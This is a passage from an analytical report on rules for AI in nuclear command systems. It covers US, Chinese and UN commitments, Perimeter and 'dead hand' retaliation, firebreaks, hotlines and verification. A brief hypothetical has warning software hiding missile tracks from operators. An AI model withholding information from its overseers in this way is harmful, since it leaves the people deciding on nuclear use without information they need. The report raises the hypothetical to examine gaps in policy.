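Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*,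 2026). That dialogue could take up AI in command systems and, unlike the American-Chinese one, would include Russia.

### American law and the UN votes

Congress wrote part of the American commitment into law in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for people to take positive action to carry out a presidential decision. Because it is a statement of policy, it sets no test that an AI function has to pass. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

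The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

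The UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of whole command, control and communications systems, not just the launch decision. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to rule out systems that autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not call for a ban on AI, and its resolution isn't legally binding.

Britain and France thus voted against a resolution that cites their own policy. They may have objected to extending human control from "critical" actions to entire systems, or to the pressure to publish more about how they apply it. The American objection is only slightly clearer. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the US delegation warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, but the delegation was explaining its vote against a separate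 resolution on military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. The Assembly adopted the new one by 167 votes to 5.

Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. There seems to be no public report yet of a second vote.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not produced a rule either. Its members failed to reach consensus at their May 2026 review conference, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined it, so a consensus text would not have committed them.

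Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, who reject these weapons altogether, have gone further. On 4 December 2026, they warned about AI in command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the call came only from states without nuclear weapons.

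### What the rules mean for the three jobs

The next table shows how each rule would probably apply. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, because governments haven't published official ones for these jobs.

| Rule | Warning alerts | Maintenance forecasts | Target checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statements | Probably applies, since alerts inform the decision | Doesn't apply to warheads | Unclear, since planners check most records long before any decision |
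| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| American law, section 1638 | Doesn't apply directly | Applies if an error could weaken a weapon's safeguards | Doesn't apply directly |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Unclear, since an alert may not count as a decision | Doesn't apply | Applies to a major strike, but perhaps not to the records behind it |
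| UN resolution 80/23 (not binding) | Applies | Applies only to NC3 equipment | Probably applies, since the United States counts adaptive planning as part of NC3 |

Suppose Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software, which is in development, hid tracks from operators when it classified them as false. No person would approve each removal, and a hidden track might be a real missile. This would not conflict with the 2024 statement, because a leader would still decide whether to launch. It might conflict with the American policy, since hiding a missile track could be an action "critical to informing" the President. But an official could reply that operators supervise the software as a whole, and the policy's wording does not specify whether that is enough.

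Maintenance forecasting is the least regulated of the three jobs, but the lack of rules also matters least there, because engineers usually have months or years to find a mistake about a warhead. The UN resolution would cover forecasts for radios or command aircraft, but extra human control would probably add little, since a technician already decides whether to replace the part.

The gap is more serious for target records. Suppose a checker passes a record that wrongly lists a hospital as a command post, and planners include the site in a prepared option. If the President chooses that option years later, a human has made the decision, as all these governments promise, but he has no practical way to know about the error. A useful rule would have to apply in peacetime, when planners accept the record, and require them to check the original evidence for every flagged site.

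Even where the rules apply, they require human involvement without specifying what the person must do. They set no maximum error rate or minimum review time, and they do not require the original sensor readings to be kept. The experiments on automation bias showed that people often accept wrong outputs, and an officer who accepted every output without checking it would still technically meet the requirement for human involvement.

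### A supporting role for AI

Cotton wants AI to speed up and improve human decisions while people keep control of critical actions. McGuire argues more strongly for AI, calling the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection. He thinks the restriction should cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as an American commission on AI also recommended in 2021.

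McGuire's position is attractive because it puts the prohibition where a mistake would be irreversible, without holding back useful tools. Its weakness is that it assumes informing a decision is clearly separate from making it. If software shows that an attack is 99% likely and the president has three minutes to respond, the output has already settled much of the decision. The position is most convincing for tools whose output an officer can quickly check against the original data, and less so for tools that merge everything into one assessment.

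The 2024 statement does not prevent governments from integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, and others doubt that governments are keeping AI to a supporting role in practice. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has welcomed the statement but writes that both the United States and China show signs of such deeper integration.

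### Automatic retaliation and Perimeter

In 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US "dead hand", a system that would respond to a nuclear attack automatically. They argued that newer missiles could leave a president too little time to decide, and that a guaranteed response would deter an attack on Washington.

In the earlier worked example, assessing a warning, briefing the President and sending an order took 14 minutes. With only ten minutes of warning, the first warheads would land before an order could take effect, even if the President decided instantly.

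But automation would save time without making the warning more reliable. In the earlier illustration, the system raised a false alarm about every 27 years, and a second sensor wrongly confirmed about 11% of them. A machine that launched whenever both sensors agreed would launch by mistake about once every 250 years. Over 30 years of service, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be about 11%. Real systems could do better or worse, but a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack would find these odds very hard to justify.

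Russia's Perimeter, the usual precedent, has a safer trigger. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the Soviet system had to be switched on first, and then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the link to the leadership and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker only if that link was dead. A false missile warning such as Petrov's would not have met these conditions, because nothing had exploded.

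This makes Perimeter a poor precedent for a machine that launches on warning. Its two worst possible errors were mistaking something else for a nuclear explosion and taking a broken communications link as a sign that the government had been destroyed. A single large accident could conceivably have caused both, leaving the official in the bunker as the last safeguard.

Because of that official, Perimeter would arguably satisfy the 2024 promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise doesn't specify which human must have control, how much that person must know, or whether the machine may determine when that person takes over.

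A country might also automate retaliation to make its threats more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether it does in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat meant to stop NATO from helping Estonia. The researchers randomly varied whether the threat was ambiguous or explicitly nuclear, and whether a human or an automated system would carry it out.

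Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made people more willing to give in. All three studies also gave some evidence that automated threats worked better than those left to humans, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Their later summary for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), omits that caveat. The automated threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because the public became more supportive of military spending than after an ambiguous threat. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

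A survey can't show how a government would behave with its cities at risk, and the researchers stress that they do not recommend such systems. Still, the result suggests that a state could see an advantage in removing human control, so it is unsafe to assume that every government would want to keep it.

### Firebreaks, red lines and hotlines

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argues that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but not enough, because there is no agreement on how to define it or who is accountable. He wants a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

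Kimball doesn't specify how a firebreak would work. One version could be a fixed rule, outside the learned model, that stops the model's output from changing the readiness of nuclear forces until two people have separately approved the change. Such a rule could have kept the American command aircraft on the ground in June 1980, when it took off after officers knew that the warning was false.

The same rule could be harmful in a real attack, when a few minutes might decide whether bombers escape. It would be better to require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse and let crews start their engines without it. A firebreak also doesn't help when software fails to report a real missile, because there is then no escalation to block.

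Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This may reduce the pressure for automation more than his other proposal, because a president who can wait has much less use for software that saves two minutes. Critics could reply that waiting puts land-based missiles and leaders at risk, so the proposal is easier to accept for a country with secure submarines and dependable communications.

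Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, the American and Chinese experts who studied AI intrusions into nuclear networks, favour narrower rules. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such networks. Jiang proposes red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking a nuclear command system. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that two countries can't use the same words for very different levels of automation. For anomaly detection, warhead maintenance and targeting-data checks, this definition would probably matter more than the red lines, which concern launches and attacks. It could specify, for example, that operators must be able to see every original sensor report.

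Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, for which there is some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. In 1987 they agreed to create risk reduction centres, which later also handled cyber incidents. The new American-Chinese incident channel may be a step in this direction, but it is unclear from the public description whether it will connect the two militaries.

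A hotline is useful only if somebody with authority answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She expects Chinese officers to wait for a decision from their leaders, which could take days. A delay that long might be acceptable after a suspicious network intrusion, but it would make the hotline useless during a missile warning. Regular test calls and standing permission for duty officers to say "we are investigating" would help.

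Neither China nor the United States has publicly endorsed the proposals. China handles AI through its Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while several American agencies share the responsibility, so even finding the right people for technical talks could take time.

### What rivals could verify

Nuclear treaties have worked partly because inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same, although a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

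Even if inspectors had a perfect way to examine software, a country could show them one version and install another after they left. It would also be reluctant to show them the real version, because knowledge of how a warning system works could help an enemy deceive it.

Rivals could still check some things outside the software itself. They can read each other's published policies, make test calls on a hotline and record whether the other side reports incidents as promised. Satellites can show whether bombers are on alert, but not why. In principle, inspectors could confirm that a launch console needs two people to operate it, but no nuclear-armed state seems likely to let a rival into its command posts. A visit also would not show how often the two people question the information on their screens.

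Outsiders must take the most important promises on trust because they cannot tell whether software hides missile tracks, how carefully operators review alerts, or whether a learned model produced the assessment that reaches a president. A claim to have automated retaliation would be just as hard to check, so a government might bluff, and its rivals would have to plan as if the claim were true.

Rules for the supporting jobs depend less on trust between rivals than limits on launch authority do. A country that shows its operators every missile track, or checks its target records against the original evidence, makes its own mistakes less likely whether or not its rivals do the same, so it could adopt such rules without waiting for a treaty. The rules would give its operators more work and, in some cases, slow its response.
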